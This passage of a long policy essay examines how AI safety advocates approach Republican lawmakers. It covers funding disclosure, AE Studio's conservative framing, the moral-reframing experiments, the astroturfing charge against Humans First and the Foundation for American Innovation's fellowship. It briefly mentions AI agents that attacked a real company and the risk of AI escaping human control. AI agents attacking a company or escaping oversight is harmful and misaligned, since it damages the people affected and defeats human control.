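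More generally, the method lacks a comparison group. A few funders support so much of AI safety that almost any panel of its experts will have links to them. If 70% of the organisations able to investigate the incident had taken money from these funders, two chosen at random would both have taken it about half the time. The Review could have compared employees of AI companies who signed the open letter with colleagues who did not. If ties to the movement were much more common among the signatories, the map would help explain who signed. If the ties were equally common in both groups, it would show only that the field is small.

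The Review's map shows that several people who investigated the incident and several who campaigned after it come from overlapping circles. A Republican staff member has good reason to want to know this before relying on METR's report. She can then check the report's evidence, which doesn't depend on who paid for it, or ask an investigator from outside those circles to repeat the analysis.

### Studies of political ties and trust

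In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) tested how people react when they learn of a political tie. The scientific journal Nature had endorsed Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 American participants about the endorsement and the rest about changes to the journal's visual design. He then measured their trust in Nature and offered them its articles on COVID-19 vaccines.

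Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less. They also asked for the vaccine articles over a third less often than those in the control group. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters trusted Nature only slightly more, and most of the changes among them were too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement did little to change opinions of Biden or Trump.

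The most important result for mentors may be the effect on scientists who had endorsed nobody. A mentor who campaigns publicly for one party could make it harder for her fellow to be heard by the other, even if the fellow has never expressed a political opinion. But endorsing a presidential candidate is a much stronger signal than taking a foundation grant, and Zhang studied the public rather than congressional staff. Staff know that most experts have political views and may have learned to allow for them. They may also be more alert to partisanship, since their jobs depend on noticing it.

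*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, 2025) studied policymakers more directly. It matched documents published by congressional committees and American think tanks between 1995 and 2021 with the scientific papers they cited. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee as when Republicans did. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in politics and policy, about 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said they trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

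The overlap is small partly because most papers receive few citations in policy documents and because committees under different parties take up different bills. We also can't tell from the figures how much of the gap comes from distrust of researchers and how much from Republicans' preference for other evidence, such as cost estimates or testimony from businesses. Still, a newcomer whose reading comes from left-leaning think tanks will probably learn evidence that Republican offices rarely use. Her mentor could help by adding some papers that Republican committees do cite.

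Almost two-thirds of the Republicans in the survey trusted scientists, so a mentor shouldn't assume that a Republican office will reject academic work. The studies suggest that she has more to lose from being openly partisan than from being a researcher.

### Whether to disclose ties, cut them or leave them out

A hypothetical mentor, Ruth, works at a think tank with a grant from Coefficient Giving and used to write on the EA Forum. She is about to introduce a fellow to a Republican committee office. She could tell the office about her ties, distance herself from effective altruism, or say nothing.

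Ruth can't count on the office never learning of her ties, since her forum posts and her employer's grants are public. Silence is still tempting because Zhang's participants lost trust once they learned of a tie. Suppose the chance that the office keeps taking her advice is 80% if it never learns of her ties, 60% if she mentions them at the start and 20% if it discovers them later. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If that chance is 10% each year, the cumulative chance passes one in three in the fourth year.

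The numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows why staying silent about a tie works better for a single meeting than over a career. The Stanford Review found forum accounts dating back to 2014, so a tie can surface long after the mentor has forgotten it. Ruth's calculation also leaves out her fellow. If a reporter maps the network two years later, the fellow may be working in that office and have to explain a tie she never knew about.

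Distancing herself from effective altruism works best if Ruth has really changed her mind about it. She can then say so and give her reasons, and officials may find a former insider especially credible. If she hasn't changed her mind, her statement is misleading and her old posts will contradict it. Changing a label achieves little. Less than a year after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, the Stanford Review was describing it as the philanthropic organisation of the "effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz". After a public break, Ruth could also lose funding and colleagues who help her fellows find work, and officials who dislike her employer's donor will still dislike it.

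Disclosure can give an unfriendly office an immediate excuse to ignore good advice, and it may encourage people to judge a memo by its author's friends. We can't tell from Zhang's experiment how much disclosure would hurt Ruth, because his participants learned of the endorsement from a researcher rather than from Nature. People may think better of an adviser who discloses a tie than of one whose critics reveal it. Researchers could test this by sending staff in both parties' offices the same memo with no disclosure, a disclosure from its author, or a note from a third party about the same tie.

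Until someone does, Ruth should probably disclose whatever could reasonably change how the office weighs her advice, including who pays for her work and whether that funder has a position on the bill under discussion. She could do it in one sentence: "Coefficient Giving pays part of my salary, and it also funds groups that want stricter rules for AI." She doesn't need to volunteer a forum account from her student days, her religion or how she votes, though she should answer honestly if someone asks about a tie to the movement. She should apply the same rule in a Democratic office, where the tie that needs explaining may now be a former job in Trump's Commerce Department or a consulting contract with Nvidia.

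Ruth's fellow should hear all this before the introduction, so she can decide whether she wants Ruth's name on her application. An office that distrusts Ruth's funder may still want the fellow's work, and a second reference from someone outside the movement would let it check Ruth's judgement.

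## Making the case for AI safety to Republicans

After an adviser tells a Republican office who funds her, she still has to decide how to argue. One option is translation, which means keeping the conclusions of AI safety researchers and defending them in terms Republicans already use, such as American leadership. The other is representation, which means leaving the argument to people who worry about AI because of their own conservative values and who choose their own questions. They may reach conclusions that the researchers dislike. A mentor can learn to translate fairly quickly, but a programme that wants representation has to find different mentors.

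Republican voters seem to need little persuading. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Republican officials were harder to win over, partly because investors who wanted few rules for AI worked in the Trump administration or had influence over it.

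### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, the alignment company whose survey found few conservatives in the field, tried to present AI safety in conservative terms in the months before the 2024 election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the company describes meetings with representatives of the House's AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers, but doesn't name them or say how many there were.

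AE Studio's staff began by explaining that researchers don't fully understand what happens inside an AI model, and that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. They then gave examples of poor security at leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. They left specific policies until later because they found that people needed time to take in the danger. AE Studio reports that once listeners had done so, they began to suggest measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and a role for the Pentagon.

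Republicans responded best to the themes of national security and technological supremacy. When lawmakers asked how to solve the alignment problem, AE Studio proposed a public-private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It argued that alignment research could make AI systems more useful as well as safer, so the United States would not have to choose between safety and its lead over China.

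AE Studio does the kind of research that such a programme would pay for. It says in a footnote that this made its staff reluctant to promote the idea until someone advised them to be more direct. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but it still stood to gain from its best-received proposal. A large research budget is also easy for politicians to like, since it imposes no rules on companies. We can't infer from the lawmakers' enthusiasm whether they would have supported a safety rule that the industry opposed.

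All these results are self-reported, and people are often polite in meetings. Bills, budget requests or questions at hearings would be stronger evidence, especially if offices that AE Studio had visited produced more of them than similar offices it had not visited. The members of Congress who questioned Nate Soares in September 2026 did so after AI agents had attacked a real company, and the attack may have persuaded them more than any pitch could.

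AE Studio's main conclusion was that the field needs "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to explain AI to lawmakers. It advised others to build relationships around shared values and not to feign allegiance. Most of the post, however, explains how to frame AI safety for Republicans.

### What readers objected to

The most detailed objection was to the idea that safety could pay for itself. Alignment researchers call the extra cost of building an aligned system, instead of an unaligned one with the same abilities, the "alignment tax". AE Studio hoped that this tax could be negative. One commenter replied that it can't be on the usual definition, which compares the lowest cost of building an aligned system with the lowest cost of building any system with the same abilities. The second group includes aligned systems, so the cheapest aligned system can't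 cost less than the cheapest system overall. Alignment research could still lower both costs, which would help AE Studio's argument, but a company could then use the savings and skip any remaining safety work.

The same commenter expected that the world would need serious regulation and slower development, and thought it wrong to give policymakers the opposite impression. The commenter would bet, at odds of at least ten to one, on Republicans accepting safety measures that require sacrifices rather than on researchers making the most dangerous systems safe without any. Translating a message for any audience risks losing its most important part, because the translator chooses what to emphasise by watching what the audience likes.

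Another reader worried that a Manhattan Project for safety could turn into one for more powerful AI if the government put a hawk in charge. A third thought that any mention of party or ideology would make the issue more partisan. AE Studio replied that the issue was already becoming partisan, because some on the left had attached unrelated social causes to AI safety and the right increasingly saw it as "woke".

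One reader from outside the field, who doubted the danger from AI and had been voting for conservatives, took "alignment" to mean making AI agree with the left-leaning companies that build it. Conservatives, the reader said, would want AI to obey its user. The reader also thought actual conservatives would be better at easing suspicions of a hidden agenda. Someone else noted that the post never mentioned Christianity. AE Studio replied that its audience was policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. That answer is reasonable for a lobbyist but less so for a mentor, whose fellow may end up working for a member of Congress with many churchgoing constituents.

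### Experiments on moral reframing

Psychologists call this kind of translation moral reframing. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reports six studies of it with American adults. In two of them, the researchers asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and conservatives to write one that would persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Fewer than one in ten people in either group appealed to the other side's values.

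In the other four studies, participants read arguments that the researchers had written. Conservatives supported universal health care more after reading that uninsured people spread disease, an appeal to purity, than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead. The differences in average support were modest, and the researchers measured them right after participants finished reading.

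Evidence from related studies is mixed. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) found that conservatives supported Trump less after reading criticism of him based on loyalty than after reading criticism based on fairness. Day and colleagues (2014) ran two studies. Arguments based on conservative values moved conservatives towards liberal positions in only one of them, and reframing did not move liberals towards conservative positions in either.

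A much larger experiment suggests that effects of this kind are small. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on climate attitudes with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a message that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6%, so the moral message had no larger effect. The experiment was not a direct replication, because the participants were not all conservatives.

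None of these experiments tested legislators, and none was about AI. A legislator hears from opponents, has staff who check claims, and usually wants to know who sent the visitor. A small change of opinion after reading one page of text could easily disappear under those conditions. Feinberg and Willer's first finding, that people are bad at arguing from values they don't hold, may be more useful to mentors than their second. A fellow writing for a Republican office should probably show her draft to a conservative, however good her mentor is at putting arguments in conservative terms.

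### The National Conservatism conference of 2025

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made the case for AI safety at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, a yearly meeting of the populist and nationalist right. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that in his talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", he argued that AI developers threaten what national conservatives most want to protect, and called the developers traitors to the nation, apostates, a danger to children and "betrayers of our species". The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reports that later that day he told Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

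Miller saw the talk as coalition-building. He thought that people worried about AI were neglecting conservative allies while Republicans controlled the federal government. He largely restated a conclusion already familiar in AI safety, that nobody should build superintelligence, but argued for it by appealing to nation, faith and family.

Much of the audience already had doubts about AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, denounced AI from the main stage, and two smaller sessions were entirely about it. The talk therefore can't show how Miller's approach would work on Republicans who are undecided or who admire companies such as Palantir.

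Miller got a cooler response when he posted his speech online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, liked the idea of addressing conservatives in language they value, but thought much of the talk demonised people who build AI instead of looking for common ground. Another reader wanted less about superintelligence and more about things communities already resent, such as surveillance and large data centres in rural towns. Sotala's objection matters for mentoring because a mentor who calls AI developers traitors may win applause at a conference but be unable to introduce a fellow to a Republican office that works closely with those developers.

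Senator Josh Hawley's speech at the same conference is closer to representation. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office, shows that he began with the worth and liberty of the "common man". He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and argued that AI was making powerful people more powerful. An alignment researcher could agree with most of this without ever having made it central to their research.

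Conservatives who join AI governance won't necessarily support AI safety. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, announced a three-year, $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race". It focused on American workers and values, but tied its agenda to the work of the Trump administration, which wanted light regulation. A programme that recruits conservatives and lets them choose their own questions should expect some to conclude that the country needs to build AI faster.

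### How the two approaches would design an audit

Suppose several people want outsiders to audit AI companies. The proposals in this table are invented, but each follows from a concern its author might plausibly start with.

| Starting point | What auditors check | Who picks the auditor | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual AI safety proposal, translated | Help with bioweapons; protection against Chinese spies | The company, from an approved list | The company fixes the fault before release |
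| Protecting children | Whether chatbots manipulate minors | A state's attorney general | The company must bar minors, and parents can sue |
| Protecting workers | Which jobs the system is likely to replace | The Labor Department | The company helps pay for retraining |

The translator would offer a Democratic office the same audit as in the first row, perhaps with less about China. She could tell Republicans that private auditors make a new federal agency unnecessary. The people who wrote the other two audits might see little use in hers, since a model could pass it and still harm a teenager or put a town's accountants out of work.

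Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to require tests and government approval before companies release the most powerful models. Even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. Eighteen months earlier, AE Studio had recommended "lightweight governance" and thought it "quite safe to bet" that a Republican government would not accept significant costs for alignment. It may have been correct about the government, but it seems to have underestimated what some conservatives would demand.

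The letter, too, was only partly representation. Dozens of pastors and regional activists signed it, but so did Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Humans First, which organised the letter, was already facing accusations of presenting translation as representation.

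### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised and funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had built to reach the right. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared the accusation in a post with over 21 million views.

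People involved in the group have confirmed much of how it began. Joe Allen, who had covered technology for Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, told Transformer that he began discussing the idea in summer 2025 with the two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. One of them, Oliver Zhang, and a CAIS colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, told NBC News in March that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money to start, according to a copy of the story, *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, at NBC News Clone. A Spitfire News reporter who asked about funding at the same New York meeting also learned of CAIS's role.

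CAIS also helped find the group's best-known conservative. The group was then a nonpartisan project with left and right "coalitions", and CAIS staff asked others in AI safety who could lead the right-wing one. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the conservative Tea Party protest movement of 2009, recommended Amy Kremer, who had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In April 2026 she became chair, and Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives and that its progressives would form a separate organisation.

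The link to effective altruist money is less direct. Coefficient Giving gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. The loan does not contradict her first statement, because it came from CAIS. But charities rarely keep old donations separate from new ones, so some of Moskovitz's money could have helped fund the loan. Humans First had not repaid it by the summer. Kremer would not say how large it was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

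CAIS rejects the label, writing that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". The grants aren't enough to establish what its staff believe, and the same is true of Horizon's fellows.

Schachtel was right that CAIS staff founded Humans First and that CAIS paid for its start. He offers much less evidence that donors control what it says. He wrote in April that a genuine movement could not turn from bipartisan to conservative without a revolt, and treated the lack of one as final proof. But Allen, whom Schachtel called a co-founder, left because of the split. Schachtel also accepted that the AI scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck could be genuine, and wrote that the organisers had "harvested" such views. If so, the money gave existing opinions a larger audience, and calling them fake is misleading.

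The charge returned in June with new evidence, when Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* reported that Humans First's privacy policy showed it used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. This finding fits the group's known history, since its progressive organisers could have chosen the platform before the group became conservative. Berrien also described the group's "nonpartisan" label as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the group used the label before it took that position. In July Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relayed a Fox News Digital review, which found CAIS staff in the incorporation records and a chapter of the Illinois Green Party among the organisers of one protest.

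It is harder to judge whether the group pretended to be spontaneous. It called itself grassroots, and Kremer (2026), in the Washington Times, urged readers to "harness the power of the grassroots". According to Schachtel, its website left out the founders from CAIS. But its organisers named CAIS when reporters asked in the month of its public launch. People running a secret front would probably have avoided that. At a protest in New Jersey in July, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people of varied politics who were angry about a local data centre and knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had been protesting before the national group came along.

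The critics have interests too. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which is on the other side of the fight over AI regulation. Anyone can check what he says about the incorporation records, but his role is a reason to be careful with his account of people's motives.

The group's later agenda is a better test of who is in charge. In October 2026 it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many effective altruists support export controls, so including them doesn't show whether the group is independent of its founders. Visa restrictions are more informative, because AI safety programmes recruit people from many countries and would have little reason to ask for them. One such item can't prove independence, but several would make it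 hard to argue that the founders still set the group's agenda.

### Paying conservative mentors with effective altruist money

Kremer's record of supporting Trump is about as strong as anyone's, but it didn't protect her from the charge. Critics mainly pointed to the CAIS founders, the loan and the bipartisan launch, all of which predated her time as chair. Hiring a mentor with impeccable conservative credentials probably won't keep a funder from being suspected, and the mentor's fellows may be harmed too.

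In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). When Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the group's only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. A mentor paid from such a source would have to explain a tie to a company that sells AI, which may be harder than explaining one to a foundation.

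Suppose Coefficient Giving wanted to pay Frank, an invented former lawyer for a Republican committee, to mentor five fellows. It should publish the grant and its size on the day the programme opens. It could pay for two years in advance, so Frank could publish something it disliked without losing the money. A loan like CAIS's would be worse, because the borrower stays in debt to the founders while insisting on its independence. A second funder with conservative roots would help if it paid enough for the programme to survive without Coefficient Giving.

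Frank should also choose the fellows and the topics. Coefficient Giving might then pay for a fellow's paper against mandatory audits while its other grantees campaign for them. If it could not accept that, it would do better to hire a translator and say so publicly.

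## The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship for conservatives

Since 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington that employs Samuel Hammond, has run a fellowship similar to Frank's imaginary programme. The fellowship teaches conservative policy staff about AI while they keep their jobs. FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023.

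### How the fellowship works

The first round lasted six weeks. It began with a reception on 13 June 2025, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception*, and ended with another on 25 July. Later rounds have lasted eight weeks. Fellows meet once a week for 90 minutes, over lunch or dinner, at FAI's office near the Senate. They also do 30 to 60 minutes of reading and go on one weekend retreat. FAI pays for the meals and the retreat and offers a stipend of $1,500, though government employees must ask their ethics office whether they may accept it.

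FAI's current programme page, *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, lists two to three hours of work in a typical week, or 16 to 24 hours over eight weeks. If the retreat adds another 15 hours, the fellowship takes about as many hours as one full-time working week, whereas a full-time research fellowship takes about twelve weeks.

FAI assigns each fellow a mentor, who gives career advice and helps with a two-page policy memo. Fellows choose the memo's topic, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, the programme's earlier page. Their mentors therefore have less control over the question than many MATS mentors have. Most fellows also don't need the mentor's reference to get a first job, which probably makes it easier to disagree with the mentor. FAI describes the mentors as "experienced tech policy professionals" but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tally their backgrounds,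 which they can do for MATS and ERA.

### The change of name

The programme began as the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. FAI still used that name in July 2026, when Drayson wrote in *Updates from the AI Team* that the third round was ending. FAI had renamed it the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship by the time it was taking applications for winter 2027, with a deadline of 30 October.

FAI has replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout its page, which now lists Hammond as "Director of Super Intelligence". The page doesn't explain the change, but the timing suggests that FAI was responding to Trump. In late September he signed an order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order doesn't apply to private organisations,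 but on 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", without saying what would happen to them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). FAI had a practical reason to adopt the new terms, because it recruits officials from the executive branch and has one among its speakers.

Trump's order can't explain why FAI also dropped the word "Conservative". The intended audience seems much the same, since both pages describe a fellowship for "conservative policy professionals". FAI may have wanted a shorter name, or one that fellows could put on a CV without revealing their politics.

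The new term could confuse fellows. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at every mental task, but FAI's session on "the basics of SI" introduces AI in general. A fellow who hears that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligence could reasonably think he means today's chatbots. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 may also associate the term with the Trump White House.

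### What fellows study, and with whom

The curriculum covers the basics of AI, national security, energy and reindustrialisation, competition with China, the labour market, and children and the family. Fellows at MATS or IAPS would recognise much of this, especially the material on chips, export controls and job losses. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), fellows in the second round also heard about compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling the computing power it needs.

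FAI's fellowship gives energy and industry a larger place than the older programmes do. An FAI fellow is more likely to study how to power a data centre than how to inspect one, as a MATS fellow might. FAI's heading for the subject refers to strategies for "energy dominance".

The fellowship also uses the word "safety" differently from the older programmes, where it usually refers to catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control. FAI's session on "Safety & Family" is about how AI affects children and family life. FAI had worked on this subject before the fellowship existed. In early 2025 its staff worked with the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center to help launch A Future for the Family, a project to develop a pro-family technology agenda for the right (FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025)).

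None of the headings mentions loss of control over AI, although FAI's researchers take the subject seriously. Drayson describes work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and on the concentration of power. Hammond has debated in public whether society should slow AI down. Fellows probably hear about these dangers in sessions on other subjects. The headings seem to start from problems that Republican offices already face, such as electricity bills and chatbots for teenagers, which makes the curriculum closer to representation than to translation.

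FAI names four of its speakers: Hammond; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Alexei Bulazel, senior director for cyber at the National Security Council; and Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation. The other three also have ties to FAI, directly or through their employers. Bulazel joined FAI as a senior adviser in 2023, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023). FAI held an event with Palantir for the release of Sankar's book and chose him as a keynote speaker for its 2026 gala. It also runs a series of events with the Institute for Progress.

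These speakers can teach fellows things that would be hard to learn from an academic, such as how the White House handles a cyberattack. The curriculum covers families and jobs, but none of the four works for a family group, a church or a union. FAI advertised more than ten speakers for summer 2026, so the full list may be more varied.

### Where the fellows work

FAI lists 38 people from the first two rounds with one job each. The table groups them by employer.

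| Workplace | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of a Republican member of Congress | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Congressional committee | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Executive branch or other federal agency | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Right-leaning think tank or advocacy group | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 38 |

The count involves some judgement. FAI doesn't say whether the committee staff work for the Republican or Democratic side. The "other" row includes a university research centre, a state legislature and RAND. The federal row includes the Federal Reserve, which is independent of the White House.

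Even so, these fellows have contacts that most newcomers to AI governance lack. Fifteen of the 38 work in Congress, but none of the ERA and MATS mentors counted earlier did. Three work at the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had asked for an investigation of GovAI. A typical round of twenty fellows with this mix would include about five aides to Republican members.

Not everyone on the list was new to AI. One alumnus is an "AI Fellow" in a senator's office, another is an "AI Policy Fellow" at a House committee, and a third has a technology fellowship at RAND. People like them probably knew the introductory material well enough to teach part of it, and may have joined mainly to meet the other fellows.

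The list is less useful for judging how the fellowship affected people's careers. FAI doesn't say whether each job came before or after the fellowship, and many fellows clearly had good jobs already. One person whom FAI lists as a research intern was a research fellow there by mid-2026 (FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026)), but that promotion might have happened anyway. To measure the effect, FAI would need to record each fellow's job and duties at the start and again a year later. Recording duties would capture successes that a list of employers misses, such as a fellow who stayed in the same office but took over its AI work.

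The midterm results will affect this group quickly. The winter 2027 retreat is in February, a few weeks after Republicans give up their committee chairs. Some fellows may be looking for work by then, and alumni who expected to draft a committee's AI bill may only be able to propose amendments to one written by Democrats. The results will affect fellows in the executive branch less for the next two years.

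### Two ways to train an adviser

Older programmes mostly looked for people who already cared about AI and taught them how government works. Open Philanthropy, for example, offered funding to people interested in the long-term effects of AI or biotechnology who wanted to try a career in US policy. FAI instead teaches people about AI who already work in policy and whom conservatives already trust. Remco Zwetsloot found at CSET that teaching policy people about AI was often easier than the older approach, which he later founded Horizon to pursue.

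FAI's method is fast and cheap. For summer 2026, applications closed on 6 April and the course ended on 24 July, so an aide could apply and finish in less than four months while keeping her job. Leah, the invented fellow who joined a Senate office through Horizon, applied in August, started work the following summer and then had to learn how the office worked. Stipends for twenty FAI fellows total at most $30,000, less than a quarter of one Horizon fellow's base salary, though staff time, meals and the retreat add to the cost.

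An example shows what each method leaves out. Suppose Leah and Tom, an invented legislative assistant who has taken FAI's course, both read a draft bill. It would require companies to report every AI model they train with more than a certain amount of computing power. Leah notices that a company can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computing power on each question, so a model below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it. Tom, who has had a single session on how AI works, misses this. But he knows three things that Leah might need a year to learn: that his boss has promised local businesses no new reporting rules, that a second committee will claim jurisdiction over the bill, and whom to call there.

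Tom's mistakes may also do more harm than Leah's. His colleagues have trusted him for years and are unlikely to check what he tells them about AI, but they might ask for a second opinion on a memo from a newcomer whose salary comes from a foundation. Most of what Tom knows about AI comes from one think tank and its guests, so he would have trouble noticing if a speaker exaggerated what a product can do. His knowledge will go out of date quickly, and he probably covers several other subjects and has little time to update it.

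The older method can fail at a different point. Leah may understand the technology and still never persuade the office to listen, especially if a newspaper reports who pays her. She could also find she dislikes politics and go back to research, taking her contacts with her.

A longer course would reduce Tom's problem but would exclude people with demanding jobs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) offers a part-time fellowship as a compromise. According to FAS, it pays $5,000, includes monthly meetings with a staff mentor and may add $1,000 for the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan. FAI could keep its eight weeks and give each graduate an engineer's phone number, since an hour of Leah's time would have been enough to fix Tom's bill.

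### Who pays for FAI

FAI's revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025. Foundations and non-profits gave 56% of the 2025 money, industry and venture capital 31%, and individuals 13%, according to the unaudited figures in *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). FAI doesn't say which donors pay for the fellowship.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lists among its major supporters foundations that have long backed conservative causes, such as the Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, as well as Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, made a first grant of $552,500 for work to improve AI safety, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy*. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* describes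 a later grant of $423,500 as an "exit grant", funders' term for a last payment that helps an organisation manage without them. FAI lists the funder under its new name, but that doesn't show that Coefficient has given again since.

Tallinn's support is more recent. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $777,000 from him to FAI for general support, slightly more than the $756,000 it recommends for GovAI and more than twice the $289,000 for MATS. FAI can spend such a grant on any of its charitable work, including the fellowship, and the full amount would cover the stipends for 25 rounds. The fellowship therefore has some connection to money from donors linked to effective altruism, although Tallinn does not fund it specifically.

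A map like the Stanford Review's would put FAI in the same network as Encode and the Center for AI Safety, which Tallinn also supports, but it wouldn't reliably show what FAI's staff think. In 2026 one of them argued against a pause in AI development at a public debate in Chicago. FAI lets its staff contradict each other in public and generally takes no institutional positions. The astroturfing charge against Humans First would be harder to bring against FAI, because FAI publishes a list of major donors and doesn't claim to be a popular movement.

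Industry gives FAI far more than Tallinn does. A 31% share would be about $6.2 million in 2025, eight times Tallinn's recommended grant to FAI. FAI's corporate supporters and event sponsors have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the venture capital firm a16z, all of which have an interest in what congressional staff believe about AI.

### Objections from the right and the left

Geoffrey Miller complained to Sankar that the AI industry has little in common with national conservatism. His complaint applies closely to this fellowship, because Sankar now helps teach conservative staff about AI. A populist could argue that FAI has given a movement with serious doubts about the industry teachers from the industry's side. FAI could answer that staff who oversee a company should hear from it directly. That answer would be more convincing if the fellows also heard from someone like Miller,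 and a complete list of speakers would show whether they do.

Critics on the left could raise Tim Stretton's objection to Horizon here too, because an organisation with interested donors is training people who write laws. The financial tie is weaker than at Horizon, since Tom's salary comes from Congress and he could refuse $1,500 without hardship. But the donors could still have considerable influence, because they gain friendly access to people who will keep their government jobs after the course ends.

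Critics could also point to staff who move between FAI, government and industry. FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) reports that Ball helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House before joining FAI in August 2025. In 2026 FAI announced that he was going to OpenAI as head of strategic futures and would stay on as an unpaid or part-time non-resident senior fellow. People with such careers can pass on rare knowledge to fellows, but fellows may also hear about regulation from people who have worked, or will soon work, for the companies it would affect.

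The evidence that industry controls FAI is mixed. Its staff supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, which suited one of FAI's donors. But they have also argued for tighter export controls, and FAI's president helped lead an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Heads of major AI companies signed the letter too, so it is weak evidence that FAI is independent of them, but it shows that FAI accepts some binding rules. Hammond and a colleague also risked offending allies by calling the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "a disaster".

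### Other programmes on the right

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, runs a six-week fellowship on AI for House and Senate staff and held its second round in 2026. It calls the programme nonpartisan but teaches AI policy through a "market-oriented lens", according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Participants discuss R Street's own research, and common themes include competition, consumer choice and the danger of governments "picking winners and losers".

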